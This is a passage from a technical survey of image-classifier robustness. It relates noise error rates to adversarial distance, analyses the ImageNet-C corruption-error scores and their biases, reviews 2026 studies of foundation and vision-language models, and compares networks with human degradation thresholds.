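| CIFAR-10 image, "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet panda, "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

(Ford and colleagues give the prediction for "frog" as 0.081. That fits an error rate of 2.1%, so one of their figures is probably a slip.)

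For the panda, a different attack found a much closer error, labelled "indri", at a distance of 0.024. If that boundary were also flat, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri". Either it did mislabel roughly that many, or this part of the error set is much narrower than a half-space.

Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the random errors around the first CIFAR-10 image. Averaging cancels most of the noise that differs between them and keeps what they have in common. The network still mislabelled the average, which was only 0.33 from the clean image, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy. One would expect this if the random errors lie mostly on one side of the image, beyond a fairly flat boundary.

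On average, noise training and adversarial training both increased the σ that the network tolerates and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on σ, and adversarial training on the distance. The adversarially trained network deviates most from the line, with errors farther away than its noise accuracy predicts.

A possible reason is that a CIFAR-10 image has boundaries with nine wrong classes. If nine flat boundaries at right angles to one another each account for an equal share of the 1% error rate, about 0.11%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.31, compared with 0.23 for a single flat boundary.

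Engineers do the reverse conversion when they calculate how often a structure will fail. Their first-order reliability method takes the distance β to the nearest failure point, in standardised units, and gives a failure probability of Φ(−β). In an example from *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025), a distance of 2.74 gives a probability of about 0.3%. According to the paper, the method is less accurate if the failure surface curves strongly near that point or if there are several such points.

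### A bound that holds for every shape

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for a boundary of any shape. In the original isoperimetric problem, the region of a given area with the shortest perimeter is a disc. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that a noisy copy lands in the region. Among regions with the same probability, adding a border of width ε increases the probability least for a half-space.

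Let z be a noisy copy of x, and let μ be the probability that z falls in E. The inequality is

$$\mathbb{P}\big[d(z,E)\le\varepsilon\big]\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

The right-hand side reaches one half at ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). If μ is below one half, at least half of all noisy copies therefore have an error within that distance:

$$\operatorname{median}\, d(z,E)\ \le\ -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

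When the error rate in noise is μ = 1% and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, at least 75% within 0.3 and at least 99.6% within 0.5. No training method can change these bounds without lowering the error rate in noise.

The expression is the same as the half-space formula, but it limits the distance to the nearest error from a noisy image, not from the clean image. The clean image is at the centre of the noise distribution, about 5.5 from nearly all of its noisy copies, and the theorem does not establish how close E comes to that centre.

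Ford and colleagues measured how close real networks come to the bound by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, running PGD from every copy and taking the median distance to the errors it found. All five networks came close to the bound. Adversarial training moved errors farther from noisy CIFAR-10 images mainly by lowering the error rate in noise. PGD may overestimate the distances, so the networks could be further below the bound than they appear.

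*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar bound for artificial data. The classifier must distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One trained network made no errors on 20 million random points, half from each sphere. Yet the nearest error an attack found was, on average, only 0.18 from a point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

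A flat cap of errors at that distance would have produced a few hundred errors among the 10 million inner points, so this network's error set must be smaller than a half-space at the same distance. These points are random data points, not noisy copies of one image, but they show that a network can pass a very large random test and still have errors close to typical inputs.

Some theoretical results derive adversarial examples from how close the classes are to each other, rather than from errors on random inputs. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses such results, which apply even to classifiers with no ordinary test error.

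### Two error sets that break the link

For a clean image, neither the margin nor the noise accuracy determines the other. The earlier example classifier, which is right everywhere within a fixed distance of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond, has a large margin if that distance is 2. But at σ = 0.1 nearly all noisy copies of the image land beyond the boundary, so its noise accuracy is practically zero.

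The half-space formula remains inaccurate with weaker noise. At σ = 0.035, the error rate around this image is 1%, so the formula predicts that the nearest error is 0.08 away. The true distance is about 25 times as large, because the boundary surrounds the image and the noise can cross it in any direction.

In the second example, the errors fill a cone whose tip is only 0.01 from the image and which widens away from it. The angle between the cone's axis and its side determines how wide it is, and at 90° the cone becomes a flat boundary. The table gives the share of noisy copies that fall inside the cone at σ = 0.1.

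| Angle between axis and side | Error rate in noise |
|---|---|
| 90° (flat) | 46% |
| 88° | 2% |
| 85° | about 4 in 10 million |
| 80° | less than 1 in 10²² |

At 85° the cone would look almost flat in a drawing, but the noise practically never hits it. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to the cone's axis, so the noise misses the cone even if its side slopes back only slightly. Given the error rate at 85°, the half-space formula would predict that the nearest error is at a distance of 0.49, about 50 times the true distance.

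The isoperimetric inequality still holds for this cone. A typical noisy copy is about 0.49 from the cone, almost equal to the bound. Only the clean image is so close to the tip.

*PixelDefend* (2017) describes a classifier that uses an ordinary CIFAR-10 network but returns a random label when a second network assigns the image too low a probability. Its calculated accuracy is about 90.6% on clean images and 11.0% on randomly perturbed ones, barely above chance. Its margin could be large or small, depending on how much an attacker must change an image to make its estimated probability too low.

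The shape of E also determines whether noise can defend against an attack. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) argues that adding random noise to an attacked image works if the errors form thin filaments, because the noise easily moves the image out of them. This defense fails if the errors form large spheres.

The half-space picture holds only if the boundary is flat enough. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that when the boundary curves little enough, a change in a single random direction must be roughly √n times as long as the margin to alter the label, where n is the number of dimensions. They measure curvature by the size of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side.

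Even with the most favourable constants, the proof by Fawzi and colleagues requires that ball's radius to be at least 5n times the margin. For a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 0.2, the radius would have to be about 3,000, but opposite corners of the image space are only 55 apart. They nevertheless report that real networks follow the √n rule closely. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so this empirical result is consistent with the proof, but the proof only partly explains it.

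### The MNIST exception and a check on defences

Ford and colleagues found one clear exception to the pattern, an MNIST network that adversarial training made more resistant to small L-infinity changes but less accurate in noise. In Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, the ordinary network was 96.9% accurate and the adversarially trained one 78.2%. In pepper noise, which damages isolated pixels, their accuracies were 81.4% and 27.5%. The adversarially trained network did better on only one of the four random distortions tested, a smooth warping of the digit (93.2% against 89.5%).

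The likely reason is that MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so a network can learn to round each pixel to 0 or 1 first. If it rounds at 0.5, an attacker who changes every pixel of a pure black-and-white image by less than 0.5 has no effect. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 moves about 5% of pixels past the threshold, which flips around 37 of the 784 pixels per image. The rounding makes the boundary far from flat, so the half-space formula no longer applies.

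Where the formula roughly applies, a defence that moves errors farther away should also reduce the error rate in noise. Ford and colleagues used this to check several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, denoising, and random resizing and padding. Earlier work had shown that these defences kept gradient-based attacks from finding errors but did not remove the errors. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, whereas training on noise did.

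Random sampling uses no gradients, so a defence cannot pass the test merely by hiding them. The test is also easy to run, and Ford and colleagues, in the conference version of their paper, recommend error in noise as a practical metric for evaluating defences.

The check can be wrong in both directions. The MNIST network would fail it, although that network resists the attacks it was trained against. Passing is also weak evidence of robustness. Robey and colleagues' probabilistically robust CIFAR-10 network did well in random noise but failed almost completely under attack. This is consistent with the half-space formula, under which a 1% error rate in noise as weak as theirs implies that the nearest error is only 0.04 away. The attack could move the image much farther than that.

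### Later tests of the relation

In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) tested how flat the boundaries are near the image. They replaced the network's scores with linear functions and calculated how often noise would change the label. With two classes, the calculation is the half-space formula solved for the error rate. With more classes, it combines all the flat boundaries and counts each noisy copy once, even if it crosses several.

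The estimates were compared with results from 10,000 noisy copies of each image, using networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The linear approximation was accurate at small σ and less accurate as σ grew. It stayed accurate up to larger σ for networks made more robust by penalising steep gradients during training. On a graphics card, the simplest version took 2 seconds for 50 CIFAR-10 images, while sampling took about 20 minutes.

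This supports the idea that the boundary is nearly flat in weak noise, though Han and colleagues did not search for the nearest error. Their result could still be consistent with Ford and colleagues' finding that the adversarially trained network deviates most from the single-boundary line, if robust training produces several flat boundaries at similar distances. Han and colleagues' calculation accounts for multiple boundaries, unlike the single-boundary formula.

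Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared random changes with attacks. They trained small networks to distinguish pairs of classes and used a gradient attack to find an error near each image. They then tried 2,000 random changes drawn from a ball with a radius 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the successful attack. The table gives the median, over class pairs, of the share of attackable test images on which at least one of the 2,000 changes caused an error. The last row is calculated for a flat boundary at the distance of the attack.

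| Size of the ball | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the attack | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| 5 times | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% |
| 10 times | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% |
| 10 times, flat boundary | 0.003% | 99% | 0.02% |

Sutton and colleagues emphasise that random changes rarely cause errors, and prove that for a flat boundary the chance of an error shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. But random changes 10 times as long as the attack cause errors on CIFAR-10 images and traffic signs far more often than a flat boundary at the attack's distance would allow.

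A weak attack could explain much of this. If the true nearest error is at about 60% of the distance the attack found, a flat boundary would produce roughly the observed rate on CIFAR-10. The boundary could also curve around the image, as in the ball example.

Fashion-MNIST shows the opposite discrepancy. Its images have only 784 values, so if the boundary were flat, random noise 10 times as long as the attack's perturbation should cause an error on nearly every image, but more than 40% of images had none. A weak attack cannot explain this, because if the attack had missed closer errors, a flat boundary would predict even more errors from noise. Unless clipping weakened the noise, the error sets around those images must be narrower than half-spaces.

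The studies' results on training with noise also conflict. Ford and colleagues found that it moved the nearest errors moderately farther away, while Sutton and colleagues found that it left CIFAR-10 networks about as susceptible to attack and considerably less accurate. The results may differ partly because of what was measured, since the nearest errors can move somewhat farther away while an attack still succeeds on almost every image.

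## Common-corruption curves and corruption error

Researchers test robustness to blur, fog or compression by applying each distortion to a test set and counting the errors, because no formula like the one for Gaussian noise converts those errors into a distance. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It has 15 types of corruption in four families.

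| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (stray coloured pixels) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic (small regions stretch or shrink), pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes in five severities, giving 75 altered versions of every photograph and 3.75 million test images. CIFAR-10-C is a smaller counterpart made the same way from CIFAR-10. It may be a poor substitute, since an early version of the work reported that results on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

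ImageNet-C is meant to test a network on distortions it has not been prepared for. In the early version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they only discourage it and ask researchers to state clearly whether they did so. Both versions provide four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation changes) for tuning a method before the real test.

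### From one curve to the mean corruption error

A corruption curve plots accuracy against severity for one corruption, with clean accuracy at severity zero. Ford and colleagues published figures for two such curves, measured on an ordinarily trained Inception v3 network.

| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 75.9% | 67.3% | 63.8% | 59.5% | 58.1% | 51.0% | 59.9% |
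| Contrast | 75.9% | 68.2% | 63.4% | 53.9% | 30.7% | 9.7% | 45.2% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich summarise each curve by its errors. Write E for the error rate of the tested network on corruption c at severity s. They add up the five error rates and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012. The result is the corruption error:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

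The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

Papers give it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

A network can achieve a low mCE simply by being accurate on clean images. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

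Its average over the corruptions is the relative mCE.

The two scores can rank networks in opposite orders. The invented example below has only two corruptions, and the error rates are averages over the severities.

| | Clean error | Error in noise | Error in fog | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 40% | 80% | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| Network U | 20% | 60% | 48% | 77.5 | 120 |
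| Network V | 35% | 68% | 51% | 85 | 81 |

On noisy images, for example, network U has a corruption error of 60/80, or 75%, and a relative corruption error of (60 − 20)/(80 − 40), or 100%. U makes fewer mistakes than V on clean, noisy and foggy images, but its relative mCE is much worse because its clean error is lower and corruption raises its error by more.

Real networks show the same pattern. ResNet-50, a widely used design from 2015, has a clean error of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Its mCE is 76.7, but its relative mCE is 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that corruption robustness itself barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that better clean accuracy explains most of the improvement in mCE.

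That conclusion depends on subtracting error rates, which puts accurate networks at a disadvantage. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so AlexNet's can rise by at most 56.5 points and ResNet-50's by 76.1. If a corruption made every image unrecognisable to both, ResNet-50 would get a relative corruption error of 135. Several corruptions come close to this limit, with AlexNet averaging 92.3% error under impulse noise and 88.6% under Gaussian noise.

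Robustness did improve considerably from AlexNet to ResNet-50 if we measure it by dividing corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy instead of subtracting one from the other. The published scores imply that ResNet-50 correctly labels about 39% of the corrupted images and AlexNet about 21%, so ResNet-50 keeps 51% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet only 37%.

The two scores agree more often for later designs. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, has an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. A model's mCE depends on more than its clean accuracy. DenseNet-121 has a clean error of 25.6%, slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but it has a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8).

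### What dividing by AlexNet's error does

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. This weights each corruption in inverse proportion to AlexNet's average error on it, which ranges from 56.5% on brightness changes to 92.3% on impulse noise. One extra percentage point of error therefore adds 0.118 to a network's mCE if it occurs on brightness and 0.072 if it occurs on impulse noise, a ratio of 1.6.

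The weights in the relative mCE are much more uneven. Brightness changes raise AlexNet's error by 13.0 points and impulse noise raises it by 48.8, so a point of added error on brightness counts almost four times as much as a point on impulse noise. One corruption can therefore dominate the score. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative corruption error of 229 on JPEG compression, which raises its relative mCE from 110 to 118.

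Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline would work, even an imaginary one with 100% error, which would make mCE a plain average of error rates. When two networks are close, however, the choice of baseline can change which one ranks higher. Suppose that one network has 30% error on brightness and 75% on Gaussian noise, while another has 36% and 68%. The second has the lower average error (52.0% against 52.5%), but dividing by AlexNet's errors gives the first the lower mCE (68.9 against 70.2).

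### Unequal severity steps

Severity 5 does not mean the same thing for every corruption. Inception v3 still labels 51% of images correctly in the severest fog but only 10% at the severest loss of contrast. The steps within a corruption are uneven too. Going from severity 3 to 4 costs the network 23 points for contrast and 1.4 points for fog. The numbers put the versions of one corruption in order, but the slope of a curve drawn against them has no physical meaning. (Shen and colleagues replace the numbered steps with a measure of visible change.)

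The average over severities also hides the shape of the curve. A network with 45% accuracy at every level of contrast would have almost the same corruption error as Inception v3, whose accuracy falls from 68% to 10% as contrast decreases. Inception v3 would be better for a camera that loses a little contrast in haze, but the other network would be better for a camera that often loses nearly all of it. The average also gives all five severities equal weight, although mild fog may be far more common than dense fog where the classifier will be used. Publishing the five accuracies for each corruption lets readers apply their own weights.

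### Corruptions that count more than once

Three of the 15 corruptions are kinds of noise and four are kinds of blur. If a network that resists one kind of noise usually resists the others, mCE counts the same ability three times. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) measures how often this happens.

For a pair of corruptions, they train three copies of the same network. One sees only clean images, and the other two also see images with the first or the second corruption. Let R be the share of clean accuracy that a network keeps under a corruption. With m₁ and m₂ for the networks trained on corruptions c₁ and c₂, the overlapping score is

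$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{clean}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{clean}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{clean}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{clean}}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested corruption. Suppose the clean-trained network keeps 40% of its accuracy under noise, the noise-trained one 90% and the blur-trained one 60%. Blur training then adds 20 points and noise training adds 50, so the fraction is 0.4. If noise training provides 0.2 of the benefit that blur training provides against blur, the overlapping score is 0.3. A score of 1 means the two corruptions are interchangeable for training, and 0 means training on one does not help with the other.

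Laugros and colleagues computed overlap scores for every pair of corruptions in ImageNet-C, using 100 ImageNet classes and two network designs. The noises overlap strongly with one another, and all the corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlap significantly. The two designs gave very similar results.

They then split the benchmark into the eight corruptions with the most overlap (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. The table gives each group's average corruption error for an ordinary ResNet-50 and four networks trained with methods known to do well on ImageNet-C. Stylized ImageNet repaints training images in other artistic styles, AugMix blends several simple transformations of an image, ANT adds noise that a second model is trained to make difficult, and DeepAugment distorts an image's internal representation in a network.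 The last two columns are calculated from the first two, one by averaging all 15 corruptions and the other by counting the whole overlapping group as a single corruption.

| Training | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | All 15 | Group counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 69.6 | 68.4 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 65.5 | 65.1 |
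| ANT | 60 | 68 | 63.7 | 67.0 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60.9 | 62.5 |

All four methods improve more on the overlapping group than on the rest. ANT beats AugMix on the full benchmark but loses to it if the group counts as one corruption. Counting all eight corruptions as one is too extreme, because they overlap only partially, but the order of these two methods does depend on how many noises and blurs the benchmark includes.

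ImageNet-C also omits some distortions. Laugros and colleagues found two that do not overlap with any of its 15 corruptions: a plain border covering the edges of the image and a plain square hiding part of it. Networks trained with Stylized ImageNet, ANT or DeepAugment handle both worse than the ordinary ResNet-50. For example, DeepAugment's corruption error on the square is 72, compared with 63 for standard training. AugMix is slightly better than standard training on the border and equal on the square.

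### Training on similar distortions

The rule against training on the test corruptions still allows training on distortions that look like them. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) describes a small CIFAR-10 experiment that tested networks on motion blur, which none had trained on. Networks trained on images made by overlaying shifted or rotated copies of a photograph, which look much like blur, did far better than a network trained on clean images. Training with colour changes did not help.

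To measure such similarity, Mintun and colleagues use the last hidden layer of a trained network, which represents each image as a list of numbers. The effect of a distortion is the average change it causes in that list. The distance between a training method and a test corruption is the distance from the corruption's average effect to the effect of the closest of 100,000 sampled training distortions. They use the closest sample rather than the average because a network can learn from very few similar examples. When they mixed impulse noise with motion blur during training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

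In one study, researchers trained networks with 512 methods, one for each subset of nine simple transformations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

This suggests that a method might score well because its training images resemble the benchmark. Mintun and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, from the ten of 30 new corruptions that were least like those in ImageNet-C. The ten include sparkles, a checkerboard of blocked squares and ripples of a single frequency. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with default training has about the same average error on both benchmarks. The next table gives error rates that are not divided by AlexNet's, and the last two columns show how much each method lowers the error compared with default training. Patch Gaussian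 adds noise in square patches, and AutoAugment uses combinations of transformations chosen by an automatic search.

| Training | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
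| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are level on ImageNet-C but four points apart on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth of its gain on the new corruptions, while methods that use a broader range of distortions keep more than half. The gains on ImageNet-C are therefore partly due to similarity between the training distortions and the test corruptions, but some of the improvement is more general. Five robust networks that do not rely mainly on distorted training images show no consistent decline, and a small vision transformer has a lower error on the new set (41.1%) than on ImageNet-C (44.5%). This makes it unlikely that the new corruptions are simply harder.

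The second benchmark also depends on its list of corruptions. Without two of its ten corruptions, the error would be 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, almost the same as the 57.4% for default training. Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruptions like any other data, with separate, dissimilar sets for tuning and final testing. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C do not follow this recommendation because they closely resemble the 15 in the test.

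*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that training on distorted images remains a dominant way to improve corruption robustness, so this concern also applies to new methods. Training on huge collections of web images may already break the no-training rule, so the newer benchmark LAION-C uses more artificial distortions.

### Stored images and fresh ones

Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so compression adds a second corruption to every image. This is why Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network did so much worse on the published files than on images with noise added in memory.

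Compression can also change the apparent effect of a training method. Averaged over the five severities, noise training raised Inception v3's accuracy in Gaussian noise by 27 points on images corrupted in memory, but by less than 4 points on the compressed files. In fog, it lowered accuracy from 59.9% to 54.0% in memory, but on the files the networks with and without noise training were practically equal, differing by only 0.1 points at about 52%.

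AlexNet's published errors come from the compressed files. Applying the corruptions in memory and then dividing by those errors will usually give an mCE that is too low. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by applying all their corruptions in memory and reporting plain error rates. CIFAR-10-C does not have the problem because its files store pixel values without compression.

### Corruption curves for foundation models in 2026

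Recent studies of large pretrained models tend to use their own corruptions, severities and scores. Two of the most detailed studies from 2026 do not report an AlexNet-normalized mCE, so their results are not on the same scale as ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7.

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two families of vision foundation models, OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2. These models turn an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) that other programs can use. The researchers varied a physical setting, such as JPEG quality, over five equally spaced values in a range meant to reflect realistic image editing, rather than using numbered severities. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for two classifiers built on these models, averaged over the settings for each distortion.

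| | CLIP ViT-L/14, no ImageNet training | DINOv2 ViT-g/14, with a trained final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| Fog | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

Liu and colleagues describe the models as generally not robust, although the DINOv2 classifier never loses more than 4.4 points in this test. They base this judgment mainly on how far the embeddings move. For each image, they find the smallest ball containing the embeddings of all its versions and use the radius as a score, where 0 means no movement. The score requires no labels, and classification accuracy falls roughly linearly as the radius grows. However, like other measures of consistency, it gives a perfect score to a model that produces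 the same output for every image.

Vision-language models give written answers to questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of them with 42 corruptions, each at three severities, and with seven changes with no severity levels, such as turning the image upside down. The multiple-choice questions come from MMBench, which depends heavily on the image, and MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning.

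The visible severity of a corruption was a poor guide to how much it lowered accuracy. Across nine models, mild frosted-glass blur lowered MMBench accuracy by an average of 8.1 points, while the strongest darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Mild glass blur was also more harmful than the medium and strong versions, so the corruption curve rises where one would expect it to fall. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and from warping the image. Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, but some of that drop may not be real error, because the change can alter the correct answer to a question about what is above or below something.

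Saxena and colleagues also compute an mCE, but divide by the errors of the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each collection. On MMBench, that model is Gemma-3-12B, and Qwen3-VL-30B has the best score, 62.9. This is close to ResNeXt-101's 62.2 on ImageNet-C, but the two scores are not comparable because they use different baseline models and test data.

Their second score divides the loss of accuracy by the benefit of seeing the image, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy with the image removed. As with ResNet-50 and AlexNet, the two scores can disagree. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-8B is more accurate on corrupted images on average than the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, with an mCE of 70.8 against 77.5, but its accuracy falls slightly further from its clean level, losing 5.2% of the benefit of the image compared with 3.9%.

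On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B has a loss of −6.8%, which Saxena and colleagues interpret as an improvement under corruption. The image adds only 7.1 points to this model's accuracy, and 6.8% of that is about half a percentage point, or two or three of the 532 questions. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, since all 133 corrupted results are compared with a single clean score. Fixed random seeds make the experiment repeatable but do not remove the uncertainty from testing so few questions.

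*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of 84 CLIP models under ten corruptions, which found that the image encoder's design strongly affects sensitivity to blur. An average over all corruptions would not show that a model is especially sensitive to blur.

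## Comparing classifiers with human degradation thresholds

The scores described so far compare networks with one another. Testing people on the same pictures shows whether a distorted picture still contains enough information to be recognised. If a network misclassifies a foggy picture of a horse, it has missed something if everyone can still make out the horse, but the error is no sign of weakness if nobody can. Psychologists describe where recognition fails using a degradation threshold, the distortion strength at which an observer's accuracy falls to a stated level.

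### From forced choices to a threshold

An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 labels, including more than a hundred dog breeds that few people could name. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme et al., 2018) gives people and networks the same task by grouping many of these labels into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair and bottle. A network's score for "dog" is the sum of its probabilities for all the breeds, and its answer is the category with the highest sum. People click on one of 16 icons and must guess if unsure.

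Each trial takes 2.2 seconds. A small square marks the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, the picture appears for 200, a noise pattern replaces it for another 200, and the person then has 1.5 seconds to click. The brief exposure and the noise are meant to make the comparison fair by limiting the signals the brain can send from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, because the networks in this study process a picture in a single forward pass.

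Repeating the task at several distortion strengths gives an accuracy for each. Psychologists then fit a smooth curve through these points, the psychometric function:

$$\psi(s)=\gamma+(1-\gamma-\lambda)\,F(s)$$

Here s is the distortion strength and F is an S-shaped function that falls from 1 to 0 as the distortion grows. The guess rate γ (gamma) is the accuracy of someone who sees nothing, which is 1/16 or 6.25%. The lapse rate λ (lambda) is the share of errors on perfectly clear pictures, from causes such as blinks or misplaced clicks. In the 2018 experiments, people failed to click on any icon in 1.9% of trials on average, and these trials counted as errors. Without a lapse rate, the fitted curve would have to start at 100%, so a few careless errors on easy pictures could shift the estimated threshold.

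A natural choice for the threshold is halfway between chance and perfect accuracy:

$$\frac{0.0625+1}{2}=0.53125$$

With 16 classes, the halfway point between chance and perfect accuracy is about 53%. A person who recognises a share r of the pictures and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of r + (1 − r)/16, so the halfway point corresponds to recognising half the pictures. It would be 55% with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 50.05% with 1,000 classes.

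The calculation assumes that accuracy on undistorted pictures is nearly perfect. If that accuracy is only 80.5%, the halfway point drops to 43.4%, and the threshold moves to a stronger distortion. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports the accuracy level it corresponds to and the two rates in the fitted curve.

Single points on the curve are imprecise. In most of the 2018 experiments, each person saw 160 pictures at each distortion strength, ten from each category. When a person's accuracy at one strength is near 53%, its standard error is about 4 percentage points. Fitting a curve helps because it combines the data from all the strengths.

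Comparisons between people and networks often use the accuracy curves directly, without fitting a function. The measured points on either side of a threshold can still give a range for it. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the work, gives the accuracies below for five people and three networks. The researchers turned each picture grey, reduced its contrast to 30% and then added a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel value.

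| | No noise | Noise of width 0.1 | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 93% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 49% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 42% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 28% |

All three networks fall below 53% accuracy before the noise width reaches 0.1, while people fall below it only at larger widths. Noise of width 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.058, but because the pictures have low contrast, it hides them about as much as noise with σ = 0.19 would at full contrast. VGG-16 beats people on noise-free pictures but trails them by 31 points at a width of 0.1, so their ranking depends on the noise strength.

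### The human lead in 2018

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet). The full study covers twelve kinds of distortion and 82,880 trials.

People and networks were about equally accurate when only the colours changed. People were slightly ahead at low contrast and on two manipulations of an image's spatial frequencies. They were well ahead on uniform noise, blur, rotation, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail) and three versions of the "eidolon" distortion, which imitates the jumbled look of objects at the edge of vision. Each experiment used only three to six observers, all students and one of them an author. That is too few to estimate an average person's threshold precisely, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps as wide as the one for uniform noise.

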